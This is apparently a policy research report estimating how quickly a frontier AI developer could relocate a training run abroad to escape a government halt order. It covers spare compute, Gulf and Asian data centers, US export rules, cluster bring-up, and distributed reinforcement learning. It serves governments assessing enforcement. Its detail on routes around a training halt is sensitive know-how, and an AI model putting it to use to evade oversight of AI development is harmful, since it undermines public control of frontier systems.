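The evidence largely indicates that no cluster big enough for a frontier run is sitting empty, and one could argue that this makes the whole question academic. Providers expect to sell all their 2027 capacity, and OpenAI uses all of Abilene. The largest block known to be up for rent, SpaceX's 50,000 H200s, is half the working figure for a frontier run. It is also in Memphis, so it wouldn't help a developer leaving the United States.

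A developer can use chips that are busy until the day before it needs them, as long as someone will give them up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the world's AI computing at about 20 million H100-equivalents, so 100,000 would be half a percent of the total. The largest frontier developers use less than half of what is operating. Much of the rest is used for work that earns less per chip than a frontier model might, and a rich developer can outbid the current users.

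This reply is weaker for the largest runs. Finishing a half-completed run in three months takes less computing than one building at Abilene provides, and a determined buyer could probably displace that much other work somewhere abroad. Starting a new run on 500,000 H100-equivalents would take as much computing as all of Abilene had running in July. Few sites anywhere are that large, and those that are tend to have a single powerful tenant that doesn't want to leave.

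Displacing other workloads also takes time unless the developer already controls the chips. A developer with a large enough site of its own abroad could free capacity in days or a few weeks. If it has to wait for a provider to give another tenant notice or for a new block to come online, three to four months is a better guess, and only a very generous offer would shorten that. A government that wants to know how fast a developer could move should ask how many connected chips the developer already controls in each country, because vacancy rates are a poor guide.

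## Data centers in the Gulf and Asia

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records up to October 2026, 72% of the AI computing added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. The other 18% went to all other countries combined. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, that share is about 3.6 million, 36 times the 100,000 that could finish a half-completed run of 2026 size in three months. But those chips are spread across dozens of countries, and pretraining needs a large block of them in one place.

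The estimate is rough. An older Epoch AI count of known GPU clusters put about three-quarters of the total in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis of similar data treats the Chinese figure as a lower bound because little about Chinese sites is public. Customs records can also miss chips that smugglers later move to another country. Epoch AI estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

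Country rankings can greatly overstate existing computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists 39.7 million H100-equivalents for the United States alone. That is more than twice the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives for the whole world, so the ranking must include unfinished data centers.

American companies also own many chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting chips in all countries. This makes it even more likely that a developer moving abroad would rent from a company under US authority.

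### The largest projects

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the foreign site with the closest ties to a frontier developer. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it for OpenAI. The partners announced it in May 2025 as a 1 GW cluster inside a 5 GW campus and promised the first 200 MW for 2026. In October 2026, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described that first phase as almost finished. According to Zanon (2026), *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, the full campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the UAE currently does, so the country would have to greatly expand its power supply to run it.

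The main data center builder in Saudi Arabia is HUMAIN, an AI company that the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in 2025. In November 2025, HUMAIN and the American developer xAI announced a 500 MW data center. In August 2026, HUMAIN and Together AI, an American company that rents out AI computing, announced a deal for 250 MW and about 120,000 chips. That is 2.1 kilowatts per chip, roughly what Nvidia's Blackwell chips need including servers and cooling. If they are Blackwells, the deal covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times this report's working figure for finishing a training run.

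The table lists large projects in six countries as their builders announced them. A dash marks a detail with no firm figure or name.

| Site | Running in late 2026 | Promised | Announced | Chips | Owner and operator | Main tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | None confirmed, 200 MW almost finished | 1,000 MW | 2025 | Nvidia GB300 | G42 builds, OpenAI and Oracle operate | OpenAI |
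| HUMAIN and xAI, Saudi Arabia | — | 500 MW | 2025 | Nvidia | HUMAIN | xAI |
| HUMAIN and Together AI, Saudi Arabia | — | 250 MW | 2026 | About 120,000, type — | HUMAIN and Together AI | — |
| YTL campus, Johor, Malaysia | — | 500 MW | 2023 | Nvidia GB200 | YTL | — |
| Google, Visakhapatnam, India | — | About 1,000 MW | 2025 | — | Google, with Indian partners | Google |
| SoftBank, Sakai, Japan | — | About 150 MW | 2025 | — | SoftBank | — |
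| SK and Amazon, Ulsan, South Korea | None, first part due 2027 | About 100 MW | 2025 | About 60,000, type — | SK and Amazon | Amazon |

The announced sites total 3.5 GW, nearly three times the size of OpenAI's site in Abilene, but almost none of that capacity is confirmed to be running. A developer that had to move this winter could make little use of these sites and would have to look to lesser-known data centers that already have chips.

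Many of those are in Malaysia. The country imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese trade data in Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny* (2025). That is about 160,000 chips, assuming $40,000 each. Some of them left the country. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling.

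Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, has attracted much of the data center construction. Asia Times reported that DayOne, which grew out of the Chinese company GDS, runs sites there and in Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Hong Kong, Japan and Finland. Since November 2026, the United States has limited Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. These limits may push some tenants out and leave room for an American developer, though the space would probably be spread over several buildings with different owners.

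Developers have announced sites of similar size in Europe. In May 2025 the Emirati investment company MGX, the French developer Mistral, Nvidia and France's public investment bank presented plans for a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, near Paris, with the first part due in 2028. The developer Start Campus plans a 1.2 GW site at Sines in Portugal. In July 2025 the cloud company Nscale and the industrial group Aker announced a 230 MW site near Narvik in Norway, with 100,000 Nvidia chips planned by the end of 2026. If the Narvik project has kept close to that schedule, it will have about as much computing capacity as the first phase of Stargate UAE, and it is much further from a war.

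### The strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against it. The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence work.

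Data centers are large and hard to hide. An attacker can take a whole cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling its transformers, generators or cooling. Builders can reinforce walls, build underground, jam drones or install air defenses. Brookings considers these measures costly and doubts that they would hold against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

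An executive of a state AI company told El Colombiano that construction at Stargate UAE had never stopped. But Iran later named the project as a target, and in September the UAE changed its plans. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reported, citing Reuters, that a network of smaller, hardened sites would replace the single ten-square-mile campus.

That change matters more for relocation than the damage did. A dispersed network might offer the same total computing, but it would suit RL much better than pretraining. If the developer keeps copies of its checkpoints in another country, the danger of losing a run to a drone is smaller than it looks, and the main loss would be the weeks or months needed to find another cluster.

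### When a whole frontier run could fit abroad

At Abilene's ratios of chips to power, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold between 170,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt used by its computers, or about 850 per megawatt when cooling and other overheads are included. The estimate is a range because announcements often don't specify which kind of megawatt they mean.

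That is enough to repeat the largest run of early 2026. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, the outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos model, would take between 76 and 111 days there. By the time the site opens, though, the frontier will have moved on. If the estimate for Mythos describes the frontier in January 2026, the number of H100-equivalents needed to finish a new frontier run in about three months is:

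chips needed = 200,000 × 2^(months since January 2026 / doubling time in months)

The doubling time is uncertain. The computing power of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every 7 months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. With a 7-month doubling time, the formula gives 2.2 million chips for January 2028, close to Epoch AI's projection of 2.5 million for the largest run of late 2027. The world's total AI computing power has grown at about the same pace since 2022, by a factor of 3.3 a year, according to Stanford HAI. Runs may grow more slowly, for instance if money or electricity runs short, so the table below also shows results for an assumed doubling time of 9 months.

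In the fast construction scenario, 200 MW start up in January 2027 and the other 800 MW within a year. Abilene took a little more than a year to go from its first working building to its last. In the slow scenario, the first 200 MW arrive in mid-2027 and another 200 MW every year after. Both scenarios assume that chips installed after the first phase do twice as much work per megawatt, which is a guess about Nvidia's newer generations.

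| Date | Needed, runs double every 7 months | Needed, runs double every 9 months | Fast site | Slow site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0.66 million | 0.50 million | 0.17–0.25 million | None |
| January 2028 | 2.2 million | 1.3 million | 1.5–2.2 million | 0.17–0.25 million |
| January 2029 | 7.1 million | 3.2 million | 1.5–2.2 million | 0.5–0.7 million |

With fast construction, a site in the Gulf could first hold a whole new frontier run around January 2028. The run would fit comfortably if runs double every 9 months and only just, at the top of the range, if they double every 7. A year later the site would be too small again unless the builders had kept expanding it. With slow construction, the site would never be large enough. If runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have on average since 2020, even the fast-built site would be too small in 2028. A developer willing to spend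 six months training a model instead of three would need half the chips.

The slow case seems more realistic for any single site in the UAE, because the new plan favors several smaller ones. Builders still have strong reasons to hurry. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100 MW data center in the United States more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5% of its value. It also finds that getting power quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. The Gulf has no obvious advantage in speed, since Brookings notes that the United States already connects new data centers faster than most countries. Epoch AI warned in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

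A developer that moved training abroad would more often be finishing a run than starting one, so governments have reason to worry about relocation before 2028. If a halt order interrupted a new frontier run at its midpoint in January 2027, finishing it on the 200 MW first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would take four to six months. If the run were 90% complete, finishing it would take 25 to 36 days. The first phase is therefore already large enough to make relocation a concern, if OpenAI could free all of it for training.

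### Who may install chips where

American export rules determine which companies can accumulate chips in which countries before any halt order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control office, administers them.

BIS eased its export rules for the UAE on 10 July 2026 (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It still requires a license to send advanced AI chips there, but exempts UAE government agencies and a list of approved companies. The exemption covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

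Anthropic is not on the published list. It could ask to join, and the rule gives the Commerce Secretary 30 days to decide and BIS five more to notify the company. Until it is added, Anthropic needs a license to install its own chips in the UAE, but OpenAI does not.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could rent chips there from Amazon, which is approved. The exemption applies only if every end user is approved, and lawyers could argue over whether a customer who logs in from San Francisco is an end user. BIS reads a related rule on Chinese companies broadly. Under that rule, it counts a remote customer as an end user if the customer uses more than half of a data center's computing, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

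G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on the list only until 6 April 2027. After that, they must have become US companies or apply again. The rule does not approve MGX, but BIS intends to look favorably on license applications that involve it. At first, the exemption's legal basis was also slightly weak for the most powerful chips. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the July rule changed the binding text only for a less powerful category and covered the rest through a statement about enforcement. The November rule then added a UAE license requirement to the regulations themselves, with an exception for approved companies.

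That rule took effect on 19 November. It also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a heightened risk that buyers will pass them on. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt as long as the monthly reports are filed. The exemption covers Anthropic and OpenAI.

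| Destination | What an American developer needs to bring in advanced chips |
|---|---|
| UAE | Nothing if it is on the approved list, otherwise a license |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Monthly reports |
| Saudi Arabia | A license |
| India, Japan, South Korea, most of Europe | Usually nothing |

BIS already required licenses for Saudi Arabia's country group. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized HUMAIN and G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each. The Together AI deal involves more than three times as many chips as HUMAIN was authorized to buy, so unless later approvals have covered the difference, the US government can still slow that project by withholding licenses.

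The monthly reports from the five countries could help a government work out where a developer might move. They must name the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the computing performance of the chips. Over time, they would show BIS how many chips each American company had taken to, say, Malaysia, but not what the company does with them or how many chips arrived before the rule. Malaysia may fill part of that gap, since its trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

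All these rules govern shipments, so they work slowly. They would have little effect on a developer that already had enough chips abroad and switched them from serving customers to training, unless an individual license set conditions on how the chips were used.

### What the host country gains

Brookings is studying these questions in a series of papers. The first, from August 2026, sets out the concerns but does not yet estimate how likely each one is. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, funds the project, and Google is itself building data centers abroad.

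The host government may be able to use local law to force a company to hand over data or change how it runs the site. Even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always fit American interests. In a halt to training, the host could switch off a run within hours at Washington's request. It could also keep the data center operating, and perhaps keep the model weights, after the developer had agreed to stop.

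Dependence on foreign sites is a slower problem. If much of American AI development came to rely on them, the host states would gain leverage in diplomatic disputes, and the companies could not easily move out. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, though it concedes that AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated. It also says the United States might end up with new commitments to defend the sites.

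OpenAI has signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and public services, and funds from the region are reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The same small group of state bodies could then be OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder. An order from Washington to stop work at the Abu Dhabi site would hurt all three interests, giving the UAE a reason to argue against it.

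For now the UAE depends on Washington at least as much. Its AI plans rely on American chips, and G42's own right to receive them without a license ends in April 2027 unless BIS extends it or G42 becomes an American company. The UAE would therefore probably help enforce a US halt order, or at least not defy it openly. It would have less reason to cooperate once it had installed several gigawatts of chips and needed fewer new ones, although chips age quickly and it would soon need more.

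## Starting a training run on an unfamiliar cluster

A developer that has secured a cluster abroad and copied its files there still has to get training working on machines it may never have used. This stage, called bring-up, can take from a few hours to most of a year, depending mainly on whether the developer has already trained at that site and whether it has experience with that type of chip.

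One slow machine can stall an entire large training run, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains in an account of training on 504 Nvidia chips. At mid-October prices, renting 100,000 H100s costs more than $6 million a day, and a hidden fault could waste several days' rent.

### The steps of bring-up

One of the most detailed public records of getting a large training run working on a cluster comes from Apertus, an open language model that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre trained in 2025. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips on Alps, a supercomputer already in service. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong.

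Engineers first need access: accounts, encryption keys, a secure connection and permission to install software on machines that another company may own. The usual problems are missing permissions and blocked connections, which the site's staff can fix in hours if they cooperate. A careful security review takes much longer, as OpenAI's slow migration of its Astra workloads showed. Outside networks can also mistake new activity for an attack, as internet providers did when researchers used the Swiss centre to check thousands of websites' rules on data collection. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, its other users would have lost access to outside services too.

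Engineers next run hardware acceptance tests. They run each chip at full load (a "burn-in") and send test messages between machines to find faulty parts. New hardware fails more often. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes high early failure rates on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The team therefore began excluding weak machines before large runs, and eventually reached 99% effective uptime. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), a Spanish team that began training on a brand-new cluster expected more faulty GPUs and maintenance stops because the hardware was new.

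A machine can pass these tests and still be unfit for a long run. *Guard* (2026) points out that communication tests typically last only a few seconds, and that Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, can route traffic around a weak link, which hides the lost bandwidth. The weakness appears only after hours of real training. A cluster that another company has used heavily for a year has probably already lost many of its weakest parts, so a developer that displaces a tenant may start faster than one that moves into a new building.

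Network tuning takes more skill. On Alps, communication between chips slowed as the Apertus team added machines. The engineers traced this to small control messages stuck behind bulk data and fixed it by changing a low-level network library. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, a message between two data center buildings takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack. Meta therefore keeps the chips that exchange data most often in the same building. A developer has to redo this planning for each new site. Some network parts also slow down without failing, and *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that slowdowns caused by congestion last 72 minutes on average.

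Storage is easy to underestimate, because thousands of chips may read the same files at once. The Apertus dataset took up only about 63 TB, but the team first kept it on a disk system shared with other researchers, and training speed rose and fell with their activity. It became much steadier after the team moved the data to flash storage. A frontier developer with a cluster to itself would avoid interference from other users, but it would still have to spread its files over enough drives.

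Installing the software mostly means finding a set of versions that work together. The Apertus team had start-up crashes that were hard to reproduce in small tests but almost certain at full scale. Replacing a faulty Nvidia compiler library stopped them. Machines also crashed because of an operating system bug that had been fixed in 2022 but was still in the newest version the centre had validated.

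Small configuration mistakes can look like serious faults. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes users who blamed crashes on a new communication library because the crashes stopped when they went back to NVIDIA's NCCL. The cause was one wrongly set variable, which loaded the wrong network plugin. Identical chips can also perform differently at different sites. NVIDIA describes a partner whose GB200s trained a large model 12–14% slower inside virtual machines (software-made computers that cloud companies rent out) than directly on the hardware.

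### Reloading the checkpoint and checking the results

The new cluster will rarely have exactly as many chips as the old one, which complicates reloading because each chip saves only its own slice of the model. Suppose eight chips at the old site each held 1,500 columns of a 12,000-column table of weights. If twelve chips share the table at the new site, each holds 1,000 columns, and the second chip has to load the last 500 columns from the first old file and the first 500 from the second. The optimizer state has to be divided up again in the same way.

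Widely used training frameworks can rearrange the slices automatically, and the Apertus team adapted its layout to the available machines during the project. Problems are more likely if a developer has written its own format. A change in the number of programs reading the dataset can also disrupt the run's place in it, so that the model skips some text or sees it twice. Engineers also have to keep the total batch size the same or adjust the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step.

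The developer then has to check that training gives the same results as it did on the old cluster. One way is to reload an older checkpoint, repeat steps that the old cluster ran and compare the model's errors with the old logs. This works even if a halt order has shut down the old cluster. If both clusters use the same chips, the errors should match closely. Different chips round numbers differently, so small gaps are normal and the engineers have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

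The hardest faults to find are silent ones, where a chip returns a wrong number without an error message. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, and heavy training can expose defects that factory tests miss. Meta traced 37 interruptions from silent or numerical errors to just seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Salpekar and colleagues now run a fixed stretch of training repeatedly and compare the results, because a healthy machine should give exactly the same answer every time.

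### Scaling up and failure rates

Engineers usually begin with a few machines and add more in stages, because each increase exposes new faults. Interruptions also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. *MCCL* estimates that even if each network link failed only once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour.

The usual reference point is Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Training was still productive more than 90% of the time. The table compares that run with later Meta jobs and with a Microsoft Research cluster of early-generation chips, described in *SIGMA* (2025). The last column is a calculation that assumes eight chips per server in Meta's 32,000-chip job.

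| Cluster | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 chips per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | About 16,000 | 3 hours | 0.5 |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 0.3 |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 | 18 minutes | 0.8 |
| Microsoft Research, first months | Over 1,600 | 4.3 hours | Up to 3.5 |

The teams may not have counted interruptions in the same way, so only large differences mean much. Microsoft's new chips failed about seven times as often per chip as Meta's did in the Llama 3 run. Meta's rate fell between Llama 3 and the 32,000-chip job, which Salpekar and colleagues partly credit to quickly isolating faulty GPUs. But at 100,000 chips, interruptions were almost three times as frequent as expected from the rate in the 32,000-chip job.

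Restarting also takes longer on a larger cluster. Setting up the connections alone took Meta 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. With a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes lost each time, training was productive only 44% of the time. Meta raised this to 80% by letting the healthy parts of the cluster continue while the failed part restarted. A developer without such a system would take almost twice as long to finish the same run, which could add months.

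The project could instead use a smaller part of the cluster. Meta lost only 3–5% of its time at 32,000 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance had 97% productive time on 9,600 GPUs over three months, although its software detected more than 44,000 faults. Once a team has automated its recovery, even frequent faults waste little time. But that automation depends on knowledge of the site's hardware, which a newcomer doesn't have.

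### Building a data center and starting to train in it

In September 2024, Elon Musk wrote that xAI had finished Colossus, its cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, in 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024), which included converting the building. Training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived, according to an Nvidia announcement published by IT-Online. The 19-day figure is the better comparison for a developer moving into a finished data center.

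Even that figure is hard to interpret because the announcement doesn't give the number of chips in the first training job. Epoch AI estimates in *Colossus 1* that construction started on 24 April 2024, with about 25,000 H100s running by 11 August and 100,000 by 2 September. The first job could have used a small share of the final cluster. xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs in February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000 came online, though it was also adding chips during that time.

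In the announcement that IT-Online published, Nvidia said systems of this size can take many months to years to build. Nvidia was praising a large customer, so the comparison probably makes xAI look better than it should. It also helped build Colossus, and a developer under a halt order could not count on that much help from an American supplier.

In May 2026, Anthropic took over the same site. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic would get all of its capacity "within the month". SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes capacity increasing over May and June across both Colossus sites. So handing over a finished, running cluster took between a few weeks and two months. This is weak evidence about training because, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic uses Colossus 1 to serve customers. SpaceX may also have spent some of that time moving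 its own work off the chips.

Colossus 1 contains H100s, H200s and B200s. This mixture makes training harder because faster chips have to wait for slower ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. The mixture probably limited the size and efficiency of training without ruling it out, since xAI ran jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's stronger claim, that the design could not be used to train Grok, is hard to reconcile with those jobs. By May 2026, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at the newer Colossus 2. A developer that combined capacity from several foreign providers could easily end up with a similar mixture.

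### How long different sites take

The ranges below are judgments, because no developer appears to have published how long it took to move a half-finished frontier run to another site.

| Site | Time until productive training | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared site | Hours to 1 week | Meta's restarts at about 100,000 GPUs |
| New site, familiar chips | 2 weeks to 2 months | Colossus, Apertus |
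| New site, unfamiliar chips | 3 to 9 months | Microsoft Research, early GB200 systems |

At a prepared site, the developer has already done most of the work, and Meta's restarts took only 10 minutes with the software and checkpoint in place. The longer end of the range allows time to reload the checkpoint on a different number of chips and test a software version that the site has not run before. A site is fully prepared only if the developer has trained there at roughly the scale it needs. A developer that has used a foreign cluster only to serve customers has arranged access and security and knows the hardware, but it hasn't tested the network under the load of a large training run. It would probably need one to several weeks.

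The 19 days at Colossus suggest that a very strong team with the supplier's help could start training at a new site with familiar chips in two or three weeks. Apertus took longer. The project began in early 2025, the main run lasted about three months and the team released the model in September, which leaves at most about five months for all the other work, including post-training. The engineers were still fixing faults during the run. The Swiss centre had never trained a model at this scale, as a frontier developer routinely does. But the developer would need perhaps ten times as many chips, so it would meet faults that Apertus never did. Two months is a reasonable upper limit for a cluster that has already been in heavy use, but a brand-new one could take longer.

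A team that knows Nvidia's software well can still be delayed if the hardware is too new to be reliable. Nvidia's GB200 systems connect 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating* reports that suppliers began shipping them around the end of March 2025, after problems that included overheating, leaks and faulty connections between chips. In August, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that nobody had yet done a large training run on them, so even experienced Nvidia customers waited at least four months. The next generation may have similar delays. CoreWeave, a cloud company, says in *What Comes Next* that it completed the first bring-up of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks in June 2026, but a provider's own test of a rack is much less demanding than a frontier training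 run.

### Moving to a different type of chip

Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia GPUs, using Nvidia's programming system, CUDA. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have their own compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the chip. Ordinary model code carries over with some work, but a developer has to rewrite the parts it tuned by hand. The Apertus team wrote a small CUDA program to speed up one of its model's calculations, which would not run on a TPU. The chips also differ in how much memory they have and how they connect to each other, so engineers have to find a new way to divide the model among them.

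SIGMA, from Microsoft Research, provides the best evidence with specific dates, though it does not name the chips or their maker. The team deployed its training platform on 2,144 accelerators in April 2025. At first, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. By July the team could train on 2,048 accelerators for more than 79 hours without interruption. The average time to recover a failed job fell from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes, and the time to return a faulty machine to service fell from nearly five days to about half a day. A 75-day run of a 200-billion-parameter model then had only one episode of unstable training.

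A frontier developer might need more or less time than those three months. Two of the three training failures the team describes in detail came from the model's design or settings, and they took 11 and 14 days to diagnose. A developer continuing an existing run would already have a working design and settings. The third failure came from an error in a standard calculation on the new chips and took 4 days to diagnose. The team found similar errors in several other basic operations. On the other hand, a frontier run would need many times as many chips, and the developer would have to match an existing model's results precisely.

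TPUs and Trainium are more mature than the chips in that study, and a developer that already trains on them elsewhere would have to adapt to a new site but not a new chip. Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, which gives it an unusually wide choice of sites. But even experienced developers can have trouble matching results. In September 2025, Anthropic said that an error in the TPU compiler had made Claude pick wrong words in some answers. The error appeared only under certain conditions and could disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools. It affected customers' answers, not training, but a similar error in a training run could damage the model for weeks before anyone noticed.

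A developer that had only used Nvidia chips would have little reason to switch to an unfamiliar type during a move unless it couldn't find suitable Nvidia chips. Waiting two months for them would usually be faster than switching. Most TPUs and Trainium chips are also in data centers that Google or Amazon controls, so switching to them would leave the developer dependent on companies under US authority.

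### Whether AI agents shorten the work

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software on their own, could plausibly take over much of this work. They can read logs, compare software versions and rewrite code for another chip. They are especially well suited to matching results, because they can run the old and new versions and immediately check whether the numbers agree. An agent might have found the wrongly set network variable in minutes.

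There appear to be no published measurements of how much time AI tools save in bring-up. Microsoft Research reports large gains with a platform it describes as AI-powered, including an almost eightfold increase in effective use of the cluster. But the team was also improving its tests, monitoring and repairs, and had no similar cluster without AI for comparison, so the gains can't be credited to AI alone. The figures are also self-reported.

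Older kinds of automation already handle some of the diagnosis. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that tracks which chips are waiting for which others. It identified the faulty server in 97.8% of the roughly 1,500 failures they deliberately caused in test jobs, and a full analysis takes less than five seconds even on 32,000 GPUs. Meta's slow investigations were into silent errors, where a wrong result might come from the hardware, the software or the model itself. Agents might help there, but they would still need time on the cluster to test each explanation.

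Some of the work can't go much faster however good the agents are. A faulty machine needs new parts, and a weakness that appears only after two days of training takes two days to find. The Microsoft team noticed one instability only after 25,000 training steps, and it didn't occur in smaller models, so short or small-scale tests would have missed it. Agents seem likely to save the most time when software must be rewritten for unfamiliar chips, and the least when the site is already prepared.

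A halt could also deprive the developer of its best agents. When OpenAI suspended training in September, it stopped internal use of its frontier models as well. If a halt order required the same, the developer would have to use older models or a competitor's, and its engineers would do more of the work themselves.

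## Moving only post-training and reinforcement learning

A developer that has already pretrained its model can continue abroad with only post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning (RL). Most of the chips in an RL run can be far apart and of different types, so a developer could assemble them faster than the large, tightly connected cluster that pretraining needs.

### How an RL run divides across machines

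In an RL run, a large pool of chips produces attempts at tasks, and a grader scores them. A smaller group of chips, the trainer, uses the scores to update the model's weights and sends the new weights back to the pool.

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly published system of this kind from Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training on scattered computers. Its trainer needs fast links because each chip holds only part of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The servers in the pool never exchange data with one another, and the pool's output grew in proportion to the number of servers. They run ordinary software for answering customers' requests, plus a function for loading new weights. A developer that already serves customers from a foreign site therefore has most of what it needs to produce attempts there.

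The pool can work over slow links because it keeps running on weights a few updates old while new ones are on their way. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this hurts learning by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on attempts from versions up to four updates old. The model's scores rose as fast as when the pool always had the latest weights. A frontier model might be more sensitive to old weights.

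Mixed hardware also matters less than in pretraining. One slow chip can hold up a whole pretraining cluster, but a slow server generating attempts for reinforcement learning only returns fewer of them. Different chips still round numbers slightly differently, and Jaghouar and colleagues found some of the probabilities from their serving software too unstable to use. They recalculated those probabilities on the trainer.

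The attempts are mostly text and take up little space. Each round of INTELLECT-2 produced 4,096 of them, or about 160 megabytes if each had 10,000 tokens stored at 4 bytes per token. The weights going the other way are hundreds of times larger, but recent work has found that most of them do not need to be sent. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), each RL update changes most weights so little that about 99% of the changes disappear when the weights are rounded to the 16-bit numbers the pool uses. Sending only the remaining changes cut this traffic more than a hundredfold and still gave the pool exactly the right weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a similar reduction.

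Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives an example in which updates to a file of about 1,100 GB averaged about 22 GB. Fireworks sells this kind of system, but its figure is more conservative than the academic one. Sending such an update every five minutes takes an average of 0.6 Gbit/s per site, compared with 29 Gbit/s for the full file. For 6 TB of weights, it would take about 3 Gbit/s if the same share changed, which an ordinary business connection between continents could carry.

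### RL runs spread over distant sites

INTELLECT-2 was the first globally distributed reinforcement learning run of its size. The team started from QwQ-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it on mathematics and programming problems. The trainer ran on a single trusted cluster, while volunteers around the world contributed a changing mix of machines.

The team still sent all 62 gigabytes of weights each time, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. Collecting enough checked attempts took another 22 to 29 minutes. The trainer's own work took about as long, so it was rarely idle. The pool did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer.

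The logistics were more impressive than the resulting model. After two weeks of runs, it scored 78.8 on a mathematics benchmark, up from 76.6, and 67.8 on a programming benchmark, up from 66.1, but it got slightly worse at following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the RL already done on QwQ-32B.

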